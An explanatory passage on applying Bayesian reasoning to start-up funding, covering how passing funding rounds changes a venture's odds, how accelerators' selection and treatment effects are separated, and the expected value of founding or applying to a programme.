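Some stages are hard to avoid. A start-up that is going to be worth $1 billion will nearly always raise a Series A on the way. If every success passes a stage, then P(passed | S) is 1, and Bayes' theorem reduces to a division:

P(S | passed) = P(S) / P(passed)

The successes are all still there after the stage, among fewer ventures. A venture that can no longer pass has no chance at all.

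The figures from Lenny's Newsletter come from Palle Broe's *Pulling back the curtain on the magic of Y Combinator* (2025), which reports that 45% of Y Combinator companies raise a Series A, compared with an average of 33%. Success here means reaching a value of $1 billion.

| Companies | Reach $1 billion | Raise a Series A | Reach $1 billion, given a Series A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator | 4.5% | 45% | 10% |
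| Other seed-funded start-ups | 2.5% | 33% | 7.6% |

Before the Series A, a Y Combinator company is 1.8 times as likely as another start-up to reach $1 billion. Once both have raised a Series A, it is only 1.3 times as likely. The advantage shrinks because Y Combinator companies raise a Series A 1.36 times as often, and 1.8 divided by 1.36 is 1.3. On these figures, much of the evidence from admission was about whether the company would raise a Series A, and that part adds nothing once it has raised one.

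The calculation is correct, but its inputs come from different sources. Broe used data on 4,939 Y Combinator companies from the programme itself and two commercial databases, and calls the results directional. The 4.5% cannot be a share of all those companies, since he counts just over 90 worth $1 billion, or about 2%. Y Combinator's *Press & Media* page gives a similar proportion, more than 100 out of over 5,000. Many of these companies are only a few years old, so 4.5% makes sense only for older batches. It is plausible for them, since Institutional Investor reported PitchBook figures in which 5.8% of the companies admitted from 2010 to 2015 had become unicorns. At Techstars, another large accelerator, the rate was 2.2%, so the likelihood ratio for getting into an accelerator depends on which one it is.

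The 2.5% matches an estimate in *What Percentage of AngelList Seed-Stage Startups Become Unicorns?* (Othman and Speiser, 2021). Of 2,622 seed investments made between 2013 and 2019 through AngelList, an online investment platform, 48% had risen in value. The paper estimated that 5.1% of those would grow 27.5-fold, which it treated as enough to reach $1 billion, and multiplied the two percentages. An actual count in *Consensus Venture Capital Pushes Toward Extreme Outcomes* (Walker, 2026) gives a similar result. Among 5,700 start-ups that raised seed money from 2016 to 2020, an average of 2.6% reached $1 billion, although this includes companies that later fell below it.

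The 33% is the main problem. As noted earlier, about half of seed-funded companies eventually raise a Series A, according to Peter Walker, who heads the data team at Carta, which makes software for tracking who owns a start-up's shares. In *Only 24 Percent of 2022 Seed Startups Have Reached Series A*, Walker (2025) reports that 51% of the companies that raised seed money in 2020 had done so, as had about 60% of those from 2016 to 2018, though he thinks the 60% is a little inflated. Carta's data does include a rate near 33%, but it is the share of companies that raise a Series A within two years in a good market.

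If the eventual rate for other start-ups is 50%, their chance of reaching $1 billion after a Series A is 2.5/50, or 5%. A Y Combinator company, at 10%, is then twice as likely to get there, and its advantage has grown slightly instead of shrinking. But the 50% isn't comparable with the 45% either, because Carta starts counting when a company closes a seed round, while Broe counts every company that Y Combinator has admitted, including those that raised nothing more. After a Series A, either kind of company probably has a 5% to 10% chance of reaching $1 billion. We won't know whether a Series A narrows the gap between them until someone follows both groups from the same starting point.

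The Series A is not strictly necessary, either. Among seed-funded companies that reached a Series B, the round after it, many but not all had raised a Series A in between, according to Walker (2025), in *Only 15 to 35 Percent of Seed Startups Reach Series B*. Where some successes skip a stage, the division has to include the share that did not:

P(S | passed) = P(S) × P(passed | S) / P(passed)

If 95% of Y Combinator's billion-dollar companies had raised a Series A, a company that raised one would have a 9.5% chance of reaching a billion-dollar valuation instead of 10%, and a company that never raised one would have a chance of about 0.4%.

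### Why the next round gets no easier

A company that has survived two rounds of selection generally doesn't find the next one easier. Walker (2026), in *Seed Series A and B Startups Fail at Similar Rates*, compared graduation rates at the seed, Series A and Series B stages, meaning the share of companies that reached the next round within two years. The rates were nearly the same at all three stages. He suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that if 50% of seed companies fail, perhaps 48% fail after a Series A and 45% after a Series B. Companies that don't graduate haven't necessarily failed, since some are sold and a few stop needing investors.

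A Series B company is closer to great success than a seed company. CB Insights, a firm that tracks private companies, followed a group of just over 1,100 American technology companies from their seed rounds in 2008 to 2010 until August 2018, and twelve of them became unicorns. Because all the companies started at the same stage, the division for necessary stages is valid here.

| Round reached | Share of the group | Chance of the next round | Chance of becoming a unicorn |
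|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 100% | 48% | 1.1% |
| Second | 48% | 63% | 2.2% |
| Third | 30% | about 50% | 3.5% |
| Fourth | 15% | | 7.1% |

The chance of the next round goes up and comes down again, while the chance of becoming a unicorn rises at every step. (The last column assumes that all twelve raised all four rounds. If one of them skipped the fourth, the 7.1% becomes 6.5%.)

The two columns are compatible because final success requires passing all the remaining stages, and each stage passed is one fewer to go. For a venture that must raise a Series A and then a Series B,

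P(S) = P(Series A) × P(Series B | Series A) × P(S | Series B)

so dividing by each graduation rate in turn gives the probability at the next stage. If half the ventures pass every time, the probability of final success doubles every time.

A venture's odds of final success would rise with each round even if investors chose by tossing coins. If 16 identical ventures are halved at random at each stage until one is left, a surviving venture's chance of being that one goes from 1/16 to 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, while its chance of passing the next stage is always 1/2. Rising odds of final success are therefore no evidence that investors can recognise good companies. They probably can to some extent, in which case the survivors are better than the ventures eliminated, and a flat graduation rate means that later investors also have higher standards. Graduation rates alone cannot distinguish this kind of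 selection from luck.

### The same round in a different market

The share of companies that raise their next round differs far more between years than between stages. *Series A to Series B Is the Hardest Startup Leap* (Walker, 2026) covers 10,562 American companies, followed by Carta, that had raised a Series A since 2018. Of those that raised it in 2020, 20% had raised a Series B within one year and 40% within two. Of those that raised it in 2022, after which interest rates rose and funding became scarce, 8% had raised a Series B within one year and 10% to 12% within two, though a summary line above the article gives 15%. The 2024 companies did somewhat better, with 11% raising a Series B within a year.

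Before the boom, the rate was between these extremes. The Angel Capital Association's *Getting From Series A to Series B Is a Tall Task* cites Carta figures showing that 25% of the companies that raised a Series A in the third quarter of 2018 reached a Series B within two years, compared with 9% for the same quarter of 2022.

The share of seed companies that went on to raise a Series A also followed the market. Walker (2026) reports in *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows* that 32.6% of companies that raised seed rounds in the last quarter of 2019 raised a Series A within two years, and that no group since the third quarter of 2021 has reached 30%. Walker's *Seed Cohorts From 2024 Showing Better Series A Graduation* shows signs of a recovery, with 12.9% of the companies that raised seed money in the third quarter of 2024 raising a Series A within a year, the highest share in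 three years.

A Series B within two years can therefore mean different things for two companies that raised their Series A in different years. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 Series A companies will eventually succeed, in either market. These counts are invented, apart from the totals, which follow Carta's rates:

| Series A raised in | Successes with a Series B in two years | Others with one | Success rate with a Series B | Success rate without |
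|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 of 50 | 355 of 950 | 11% | 0.8% |
| 2022 | 25 of 50 | 85 of 950 | 23% | 2.8% |

In this example, a quick Series B has a likelihood ratio of 2.4 in the easy market and 5.6 in the hard one. Not having raised one is a bad sign for a company from 2020, when money was plentiful and most of the good companies had already done so. It is a milder sign for a company from 2022, because 89% of its contemporaries haven't raised one either.

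A Series B may be stronger evidence of success when fewer companies raise one, but it isn't necessarily. If investors had cut Series B rounds at random during the downturn, eventual successes and other companies would have lost the same proportion of rounds, and a company with a Series B would have an 11% chance of success in both years. Investors may also have retreated to companies that other investors already liked, in which case the cascade model applies and an outsider would learn very little from the extra selectivity. The downturn could also have reduced the number of eventual successes. Carta's rates aren't enough to distinguish between these possibilities, and the companies of 2022 are too young for their successes to be counted. For now, an investor can compare a company with others that raised in the same quarter, since a likelihood ratio measured in 2020 reflects different market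 conditions.

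## Whether programmes pick successful ventures or help make them

A programme's ventures may do well because its staff picked companies that would have done well anyway, or because its money, advice and contacts improved them.

Suppose a programme accepts one company, but a clerk sends the letter to another with a similar name, and the programme honours the mistake. The second company gets everything that admitted ventures get, although nobody chose it. Its probability of success is not the invented programme's 9.3%, because that is the success rate of ventures the staff picked. The clerk's mistake is an intervention, an event that puts a venture into the programme regardless of its merits. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(S | do(A)) for the probability of success under such an intervention, to distinguish it from P(S | A). Conditioning on admission narrows the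 population to the ventures the staff chose, whereas intervening leaves the population as it was and changes what happens to a venture in it.

An outsider who knows only that the second company is in the programme should still say 9.3%. If she hears about the clerk, she should use the other probability because her evidence has changed.

### Splitting the gap

In the population of 10,000 ventures, 20 of the 216 admitted ventures succeed (9.3%), as do 180 of the other 9,784 (1.8%). Before rounding, the gap is 7.4 percentage points. Splitting it requires a number that nobody can observe, which is how many of the 216 would have succeeded without the programme. Suppose it is 15, or 6.9%. Write r₁ for the success rate of the admitted ventures, r₀ for the rate of the others, and c for the rate that the admitted ventures would have had without the programme. Then

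r₁ − r₀ = (r₁ − c) + (c − r₀)

7.4 points = 2.3 points + 5.1 points

The first bracket is the treatment effect, the difference the programme made to the ventures it admitted. The second is the selection effect, the difference that would have existed between the two groups anyway. Without the programme's help, the same choices would have had a likelihood ratio of 3.8 instead of 5.

Either effect can be negative. A programme that deliberately takes founders with poor prospects and brings them up to the average would look useless in a comparison of success rates.

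The 2.3 points is the programme's effect on the ventures it chose, so its effect on the company that got in by mistake could be different. With no programme, 195 of the 10,000 ventures (1.95%) would succeed. If the programme adds 2.3 points to any venture's chance, a venture placed in it at random has a 4.3% chance of success. If it instead raises every venture's chance by a third, as it did on average for the 216, that venture has a 2.6% chance.

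### Who needs which number

An investor judging an admitted venture needs only the 9.3% success rate, not how much of it comes from selection and how much from the programme's help. That split matters to her only if the programme changes. If the programme kept choosing ventures equally well but stopped helping them, their success rate would fall to 6.9%.

A founder deciding whether a place is worth its price needs to know the treatment effect. Early accelerators typically took 6% to 8% of a company for $15,000 to $20,000, according to *Do Accelerators Work?* (Hallen, Cohen and Bingham, 2019). In the example, joining on those terms raises a founder's chance of success by 2.3 percentage points, not 7.4. Being accepted is evidence that her company will succeed, but it is equally strong evidence if she turns the place down. If she knows nothing else that sets her company apart from the others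 admitted, her chance of success once accepted is 6.9% if she declines and 9.3% if she joins.

The benefit of a programme's reputation counts here as an effect of the programme. If investors back a company because a famous programme admitted it, the programme has helped the founder even if she learned nothing there. A government paying for the programme might see this differently, since those investors may have passed over another company to back hers.

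### Just above and just below the line

Researchers cannot observe the same venture both with and without a programme, so they look for rejected ventures that closely resemble accepted ones. When a programme scores its applicants, ventures just above and just below the cut-off should be about equally good, but those above it are much more likely to get in. A jump in outcomes at the cut-off is then evidence of a treatment effect. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

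In *The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance*, Kerr, Lerner and Schoar (2011) compared ventures just above and just below the level of interest at which funding became much more likely. They studied two American groups of angel investors, Tech Coast Angels in southern California and CommonAngels in Boston. Members of such groups hear pitches together and then decide whether to invest. At Tech Coast Angels, 64% of ventures interested no member. The group funded 17% of the ventures that interested 15 to 19 members, but 38% of those that interested 20 to 24. Neither group had a written cut-off, so Kerr and his co-authors inferred one for each from jumps like this. They kept 130 ventures near the cut-offs that had pitched between 2001 and 2006, and traced them to December 2010. At Tech Coast Angels, where they could check, the ventures on either side were similar in size, industry, stage and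 the amount of money sought.

The table gives differences in percentage points. Being above the line raised a venture's chance of funding by only 32 points, because the groups backed some ventures below it and declined many above it. If being funded caused the whole difference between funded and unfunded ventures, and had the same effect on every venture, outcomes should therefore jump at the line by about a third of that difference. The middle column gives this expected jump.

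| Outcome by December 2010 | Funded minus unfunded | Expected jump at the line | Actual jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still operating, or sold or listed successfully | 20 | 6 | 22 |
| Sold or listed successfully | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Had a patent | 16 | 5 | 19 |
| Raised venture money later | 21 | 7 | 7 |

The jump in survival is more than three times what funding should have produced. Chance could explain much of the excess, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 38 points. Angel money may also matter more to borderline ventures than to others. Or the angels' attention may have helped some ventures they didn't fund, since members wrote about twice as many documents on ventures above the line. More worryingly, ventures above the line may have been better in ways the records missed, such as the quality of the founders. Kerr and colleagues rely on the jumps only for the direction of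 the effects, which seems right.

They also found no significant jump in later fundraising, and suggested that access to capital may not be the angels' most important contribution. That conclusion is hard to draw from so few ventures. The jump they did find, 7 points, is what one would expect if angel funding raised the chance of later finance by 21 points. When they adjusted for industry, year and angel group, the jump became a fall of 3 points, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the data are compatible with either a large benefit or none.

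The same records allow a rough estimate of the selection effect. Across 2,385 ventures that approached Tech Coast Angels, those the group funded were 56 percentage points more likely than the rest to appear in a commercial database as having raised venture money. Among the 87 ventures near the cutoff, the difference was 43 points. The other 13 points, about a quarter of the raw gap, came from comparing funded ventures with much weaker ones. Raising venture money is a poor outcome measure here, though, because it includes the angels' own investment.

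The positive effect on survival does not seem limited to these two groups. *The Globalization of Angel Investments* (Lerner, Schoar and colleagues, 2015) compared applicants just above and below the funding cut-offs of 13 angel groups with investments across 21 countries, and found that funding improved growth, performance and survival.

### Cash and schooling in Chile

Start-Up Chile is a government accelerator that brings founders from around the world to Santiago for six months. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) uses records of 3,258 applicants, 616 of whom took part. Outside judges ranked the applicants in each round, and roughly the top 100 received about $40,000 and shared office space without giving up equity.

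Participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely than other applicants to raise capital afterwards. Near the cut-off, however, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee found that the cash and office space had no significant effect on fundraising, staff numbers or survival. The judges may simply have picked ventures that would have raised money anyway. Or the programme may have helped strong ventures but not borderline ones, since this comparison measures the effect only on ventures whose place depended on which side of the cut-off they fell. Officials made exceptions to the ranking and some founders declined their places, so ranking above the cut-off raised the chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points. The comparison therefore depends on about one in six ventures near the cut-off, and a modest benefit to them would have been hard to detect.

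Two months after arriving, founders in the programme could also compete for a place in a small school, which gave them monthly half-hour meetings with staff and industry experts, introductions to prominent visitors, and publicity. Of the 276 ventures that competed, 59 got in. The school took 8% of those with pitch scores from 3.1 to 3.5 and 54% of those with scores from 3.6 to 4.0. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee estimate that schooling raised the chance of securing finance by 21 percentage points, the average amount of capital from $37,000 to $112,000, and the average number of employees from 0.9 to 1.8. They detected no effect on survival.

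The 21-point estimate is larger than the simple 9-point difference between schooled and unschooled ventures. If schooling had helped every venture by 21 points, the judges must have chosen ventures whose prospects were 12 points worse than those of the ventures they turned down. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee think this unlikely because the judges' task was to find the best. They argue that borderline ventures gained more from the school than the top scorers did, because the top scorers already had more of the skills and contacts it supplied. If they are right, a founder with excellent contacts should expect to gain less than 21 points.

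The evidence that the school helped is only suggestive. The p-value for fundraising (the probability of an effect at least this large arising by chance if schooling did nothing) was 0.074, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and it rose to 0.115 when a single venture was left out. Schooled ventures also got both teaching and publicity, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Leatherbee, who co-wrote the study, sat on the programme's advisory board during the research.

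### A lottery in Nigeria

Choosing participants at random removes the selection effect, apart from chance differences between the groups. *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (McKenzie, 2017) studied YouWiN!, a national business plan competition that the Nigerian government launched in 2011. Almost 24,000 people applied to start or expand a business. The organisers trained the most promising applicants for four days, scored their plans, and awarded grants outright to 480 of the strongest. They then held a lottery among 1,841 of the remaining semi-finalists, 729 of whom won. Grants averaged about $50,000 and were paid in four instalments.

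Three years after applying, lottery winners who had planned a new firm were 37 percentage points more likely than losers to be running a business. Winners who already had a firm were 20 points more likely to have kept it going. A stricter measure of success is having at least ten workers, which only 0.4% of Nigerian firms have. Among applicants planning a new firm, about 34% of winners reached that size, compared with 11% of losers. Among those with an existing firm, 38% of winners and 17% of losers did.

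About 19% of the semi-finalists in this lottery who planned a new firm had ten or more workers three years later. Learning that one of them had won should have raised the probability that their firm reached that size to 34%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. The organisers picked the winners at random, so the whole ratio came from the treatment effect.

McKenzie found that winners used the grants to buy equipment and other capital and to hire people. They had no more mentors, business contacts or outside finance than the losers. Money alone therefore seems to have worked in Nigeria, whereas in Chile it had no detectable effect without schooling. The different measures of success may account for part of the contrast, because a grant can pay directly for ten workers but not for an investor's approval. The Nigerian grants did more than cover wages temporarily, though. The three-year survey took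 place 12 to 18 months after the last instalment, and smaller but still significant effects remained in 2016, during an economic crisis. Many of the Nigerian applicants probably also had fewer other ways to raise $50,000 than founders who could move to Santiago. These results are a poor guide to what a grant would do for an American start-up with several interested investors, which has even more alternatives.

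### Near misses

Most accelerators neither hold lotteries nor rank their applicants. The leading programmes that Hallen and colleagues studied received 1,000 to 2,000 applications for each group of start-ups, interviewed finalists for 10 to 30 minutes, and decided by overall impression. Without scores, the researchers could not compare ventures just above and below a cutoff, so they compared ventures accepted into four groups with those the same programmes had almost accepted. In three of the four, participants raised between 47% and 171% more money over the next two to three years than the near misses did. Some accelerators did not help, and some made certain outcomes worse.

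Near misses are a far better comparison than ordinary rejects, but staff still turned them down, perhaps for reasons that were never recorded. Staff could not have learned much in half an hour, so the remaining selection effect is probably limited. Hallen and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to what founders learned from closely spaced meetings with mentors, customers and other founders. They also found that participants were more likely to quit their outside jobs. A founder could quit without giving up 7% of her company, though she might not do so without the programme.

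An accelerator can also help founders by persuading them to stop. *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?* reports that accelerator companies closed earlier and more often than other companies, and that the ones that closed had raised less money. The proposed explanation is that feedback shows founders sooner whether their company is any good. If that is right, a study that defines success as survival would count an early closure as harm done by the accelerator, even if closing saved the founder two years of work.

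Venture capital funds rarely keep usable lists of companies they almost funded, so Morten Sørensen's *How Smart Is Smart Money?* (2007) used a model of the whole market to separate selection from investors' influence. Companies with more experienced investors are more likely to go public, but good companies and experienced investors also tend to choose each other. Which investor a company gets depends partly on which other companies are seeking money. If two companies are equally promising, the one with few strong rivals may get an experienced investor, while the one with many stronger rivals may have to settle for a novice. A difference in how such companies turn out reflects what the investors did for them. Sørensen estimated that sorting, a selection effect, explained almost twice as much of the difference in rates of going public as the investors' influence did.

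The method assumes that a company's rivals for funding affect who invests in it but not how well it does afterwards. This is doubtful when those rivals also compete for its customers and engineers. Still, a ratio of two to one is plausible for investors who sit on boards and recruit managers. Selection presumably accounts for more of the difference at a passive investor such as the Chicago fund.

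### Founders who have succeeded before

A founder's past success raises the same question, because it may be a sign of ability or it may itself help the next company. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, followed 8,753 founders of American companies that had raised venture capital by 2000. Success meant going public, or filing to do so, by the end of 2007. Founders who had succeeded with an earlier venture-backed company had a 30% chance of succeeding with the next. The chance was 22% for those who had failed before and 21% for first-time founders. (One of the co-authors gives 20% and 18% for the last two groups in a summary of the paper, Lerner, in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*. The figures here are those of the published version.)

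Past success is weaker evidence than the 30% might suggest. Founders on their second or later company had a 25% chance overall, so learning that one of them had succeeded before raises her odds by a factor of only 1.3. The figures also can't rule out that failure harms a founder's chances, because they include only the failed founders whom investors backed again, and those were probably the more impressive ones.

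The obvious explanation for the 30% is skill. The alternative is that engineers, suppliers and customers prefer to deal with someone who has succeeded, and that their support makes the next company more likely to work. Each is reluctant to commit to a new company unless others do, and a founder's record gives them all a reason to expect that the others will. If only skill matters, a founder whose first success was pure luck has no better prospects than a beginner, but if reputation attracts resources, that success makes her next one more likely.

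Gompers and his co-authors looked at timing to separate founders' skill from the help that earlier success attracts. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Founders who had started their first company in a good year for its industry were more likely to choose a good year again, which suggests that timing is partly a skill. Their next companies also tended to do better than others founded in the same industry and year. This might be because good timing and good management go together, but founders whose first company had outperformed its contemporaries were no more likely to choose a good year for their second. Gompers and colleagues therefore think that well-timed success attracted better staff and customers, which improved the next company's results. This evidence is indirect, and they acknowledge that people who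 are good at timing may also be good managers, even if good managers are no better than others at timing.

They also compared companies whose investors had made many previous investments with companies whose investors had made few (the 75th and 25th percentiles of experience):

| Company's founders | Success with less experienced investors | Success with more experienced investors |
|---|---|---|
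| First-time | 14.3% | 20.9% |
| Failed before | 17.7% | 25.9% |
| Succeeded before | 31.6% | 32.2% |

An experienced investor's backing is good evidence that a beginner's company will succeed, but almost no evidence that a proven founder's will. We would expect this whether investors pick successful ventures or help make them. If skill matters, anyone can see that a proven founder has it, so experienced investors have no advantage in spotting her and little to teach her. If reputation matters, she can attract good people without a well-known investor's help.

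When a first-time founder chooses between two offers, the relevant part of the 6.6-point gap is what the experienced investor would add to her company. If Sørensen's ratio holds for first-time founders, that part is a little over 2 points.

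## What a founder should do before and after the signal

Founders usually decide whether to start a venture before any programme or investor has judged it, but the best-known estimates of what founders earn describe people who have already been selected. This difference caused trouble in a debate that ran from 2012 to 2022 among people choosing careers to earn money for charity. The dollar figures from that debate are now out of date, but the same problem recurs with every new set.

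In *Salary or startup?* (80,000 Hours, 2012), Carl Shulman argued that a software engineer at Google who donates part of his salary might do more good by founding a company. His figures came from *The incentives to start new companies* (Hall and Woodward, 2007), which covered start-ups that had raised venture capital. Founding teams made an average of $9.2 million from their shares, and the median company took 49 months to reach an exit, so Shulman put a team's earnings at over $2.25 million a year. A correction in 2015 converted this to about $1.4 million a year for each founder. But at two thirds of the companies the founders' shares were worth less than $1 million in the end, and the top 2% of companies produced half of all the founders' wealth.

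Ryan Carey looked at Y Combinator instead, using valuations from April 2014. He estimated that the teams it had admitted from 2005 to 2009 held shares worth about $48 million each. Leaving out 2009 cut this to $30 million, so he used the midpoint, $39 million. Dividing by 2.2 founders per team and seven years gave $2.5 million a year per founder. Carey called that optimistic as a forecast, and got about $100,000 a year from the price at which Y Combinator bought shares in new companies. The programme was accepting 2.5% of applications at the time.

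In 2022 the entrepreneur Ben West repeated the calculation with newer valuations. He got $3.8 million a year, or $8.2 million excluding companies admitted after 2019, which had had little time to grow. Many of these valuations dated from the funding boom of 2021, and founders who had not sold their shares could not count on them.

### Counting the rejected applicants

Several readers objected that everyone in West's data had got into Y Combinator. West had already said that his estimate ignored rejected applicants, but he replied that multiplying it by 2.5% wouldn't correct for this, because doing so assumes that rejected founders earn nothing. Y Combinator had once rejected him, and he had still earned roughly what he estimated for the founders it accepted.

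The law of total expectation shows what each side got right. It is the rule that the average posterior equals the prior, with money in place of probability:

E(earnings | apply) = P(admitted) × E(earnings | admitted) + P(rejected) × E(earnings | rejected)

If admitted founders earn an average of $4 million a year and the chance of admission is 2.5%, the possibility of admission contributes $100,000 a year to an applicant's expected earnings. The rest depends on what rejected founders earn.

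| Average for rejected founders | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|
| $0 | $100,000 |
| $50,000 | $148,750 |
| $200,000 | $295,000 |
| $4 million | $4 million |

West was right that the first row is too pessimistic, but the objectors were right that the last row is far too optimistic. The $4 million figure applies to anybody thinking of applying only if the last row is correct. At a 2.5% acceptance rate, there are 39 rejected applications for each successful one. West valued Y Combinator's companies at $561.5 billion, so if the rejected companies had done equally well on average, they would have been worth about $22 trillion, not far short of a year's output of the American economy. Some people apply several times, which makes that total too high, but hardly by enough to make the assumption plausible. West's own success is one case, and he is more likely to write about founders' earnings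 than a rejected applicant who lost her savings is.

One reader asked how applying compares with a secure technology job at $150,000 a year. The answer depends almost entirely on what rejected founders earn, and nobody in the exchange had data on that. Applicants as a group would average $150,000 if the rejected ones earned just over $51,000. If the rejected ones took the technology job, the average would be about $246,000, before counting the cost of applying. A founder's plans for after a rejection therefore matter as much as her chance of being accepted.

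### The last applicant to get in

Even a founder who has an offer may be wrong to expect the average outcome. In Carey's data, the founders of 634 Y Combinator companies held roughly $9 billion in total, and the founders of just three of them, Airbnb, Dropbox and Stripe, held about $7 billion of that, or 78%. The average team's stake was about $14 million, of which $11 million came from those three companies and $3 million from all the others.

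Suppose a programme's staff rank their applicants and a founder gets the last available place. If her chance of building the next Airbnb is half the average entrant's, and her other prospects are the same, her expected stake is about $8.7 million. If her chance is a tenth of the average entrant's, her expected stake is $4.3 million. Most of the average entrant's expected stake depends on this one small probability, which nobody can estimate well for a particular company.

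The concentration alone doesn't prove that the last entrant has worse prospects. If the three successes were pure luck, every admitted team had the same prospects, and the average was a fair estimate for each. She should expect less than the average only to the extent that she or the staff could identify the likelier winners in advance. Selectors seem able to do this a little. Y Combinator's likelihood ratio for very large outcomes was about 1.7, and a programme that can distinguish between applicants at all can presumably also distinguish its favourites from its borderline cases. So she should discount the average somewhat, but not all the way to $3 million.

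If a founder came off the waiting list after another team withdrew, the average success rate for all admitted ventures is probably too high an estimate of her chances.

Tomasik's *Calculator for Expected Utility of Founding a Startup* applies corrections of this kind to Shulman's figure. It multiplies all payoffs above $50 million by 0.7, for readers who have good reason to think they are not the next Bill Gates. Payoffs that large made up 69% of founders' total wealth in Shulman's data, so this lowers the average by about a fifth. Tomasik also adds the time before a company raises venture capital, which Shulman's average leaves out. He guesses that each attempt takes a year and a half and has a 30% chance of working, which gives an expected wait of five years (1.5 divided by 0.3). His 30% is much higher than Carey's range of roughly 0.2% to 4% for everyone who wants venture capital, partly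 because he expects his readers to be people Google would hire.

That division treats each attempt as independent, as Tomasik acknowledges, so a founder whom investors have refused three times still has a 30% chance. If instead half the founders have a 50% chance at every attempt and the other half have 10%, the average is still 30%. But a founder who doesn't know which half she is in should lower her estimate to 24% after one failure and 16% after three. If everyone kept trying until they succeeded, the average wait would be nine years. The weaker half would account for most of that wait, and they are the ones who gain by recognizing their low chances early and giving up.

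Tomasik estimates from his own guesses that founding a company is worth slightly more per hour than a salaried job to someone who will donate the money. He adds that other plausible guesses reverse the result.

### Applying with a plan to stop

One of West's readers suggested that the best strategy might be to do some early work, apply to the programme, and give up if rejected. West had heard similar advice, which was to spend six to twelve months building enough of a company to get in, and to close it if that failed.

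In a hypothetical case, preparing an application costs a founder $100,000, mostly in lost salary. She has a 2.5% chance of admission, and a place would be worth $10 million to her. If the programme rejects her and she carries on anyway, she can expect to lose another $200,000.

| Plan | If admitted (2.5%) | If rejected (97.5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't apply | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Apply, and stop if rejected | +$9.9 million | −$100,000 | +$150,000 |
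| Apply, and always continue | +$9.9 million | −$300,000 | −$45,000 |

Applying to the programme is a good bet only for a founder who will stop. Its expected value is $195,000 lower for one who won't, which is the $200,000 loss multiplied by the 97.5% chance of facing it. A founder therefore needs to know before she applies whether she would stop. Stopping may be harder than she expects if she has spent a year on the idea, told her friends about it and hired a relative.

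When the rejection arrives, she can't recover the $100,000 she has already spent. She can stop and lose nothing more, or carry on and lose another $200,000. Carrying on so that the first $100,000 "won't have been wasted" is the sunk cost fallacy, and it would triple her loss.

With a 2.5% chance of admission, applying pays for itself only if a place is worth more than $4 million. A founder who expects to be a borderline entrant, and therefore values a place at $3 million, loses $25,000 on average by applying, even if she stops promptly.

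Whether a rejected founder should stop also depends on what carrying on would cost her and what success would be worth to her. Rejection is decisive in the example because we assumed that carrying on without the programme loses money on average, which is often false. The Chicago fund's refusal, for instance, lowered a company's chance of raising $10 million only from 7.9% to 7.4%. Suppose that carrying on would cost a founder $500,000 in lost salary and that raising $10 million would be worth $7 million to her. Her expected gain from carrying on is $53,000 before the refusal and $18,000 after it, so she should still carry on.

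### The value of information

A piece of information is worth the expected value of the best plan if you will have it, minus the expected value of the best plan if you won't. Suppose the founder in the table has already prepared her application, and her landlord wants an answer about an office before the programme announces its decision. If signing commits her to the venture, her expected gain from that point is $55,000 (a 2.5% chance of $10 million, less a 97.5% chance of losing $200,000). If she can wait, it is $250,000. Hearing the decision first is therefore worth $195,000 to her, and it is worth paying the landlord up to that amount to hold the office.

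Write e for a possible result of an observation, a for an action, and U for how good the outcome is. Then

value of information = Σ P(e) × max E(U | a, e) − max E(U | a)

where each "max" picks the best action. The first term chooses an action separately for each result, and the second chooses one action for all of them.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that this value is never negative when the information is free. The expected value of any fixed action is the average of its expected values after each possible result, by the law of total expectation. After each result, the best action is at least as good as the fixed one, so choosing after seeing the result is, on average, at least as good as committing to any action beforehand, including the best one. The value is positive exactly when some result that might occur would make a different action better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina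 Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had the result earlier in an unpublished note, and identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner of the argument.

The theorem shows why news can change a probability and still be worthless. The founder facing the Chicago fund's refusal would carry on at either 7.4% or 7.9%, so she has no reason to delay anything to hear it. A refusal could matter to her only if it took her probability below about 7.1%.

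Good's result depends on several conditions. The person must choose whatever has the highest expected utility. She must update by conditionalization and expect to keep doing so. Exactly one of the observation's possible results must be true, and she must always learn which one. Making the observation must not cost her money or take away anything else she cares about, and it must not alter the events on which the success of her actions depends.

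An application to an accelerator violates at least the last two of Good's conditions. It takes months, and admission brings the founder money and help as well as information, so part of the $10 million in the example is the value of the place itself. A rejection can also do damage if a co-founder loses heart, or if an investor hears about it and accepts the programme's judgement. Founders who avoid applying for fear of bad news are making a mistake under Good's conditions, but their caution may be reasonable if the bad news would spread.

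The theorem also requires her to put a single number on each probability. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it fails for people who can't, under the plausible rules for making decisions with imprecise probabilities. A founder who can say only that her chance of success is somewhere between 1% and 10% may be in that position. I. J. Good's advice is still a sensible default for her, but the theorem no longer proves that it is right.

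### When the average is worth very little

All these calculations treat a 2.5% chance of $10 million as worth $250,000, but few people with ordinary savings would value it that highly. Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, measured how much this matters for American founders who had raised venture capital. The founders received an average of $5.8 million in cash at exit, but almost three quarters received nothing and a few received over $1 billion.

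Economists describe attitudes to such gambles with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, written γ. The utility of wealth w is

u(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

or the logarithm of w when γ is 1. At γ = 0 every dollar counts equally. At γ = 2 utility is −1/w, so doubling a person's wealth is a fixed fraction of the way to the best she could ever feel about money, and each further million adds less. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure sum that she would find just as good.

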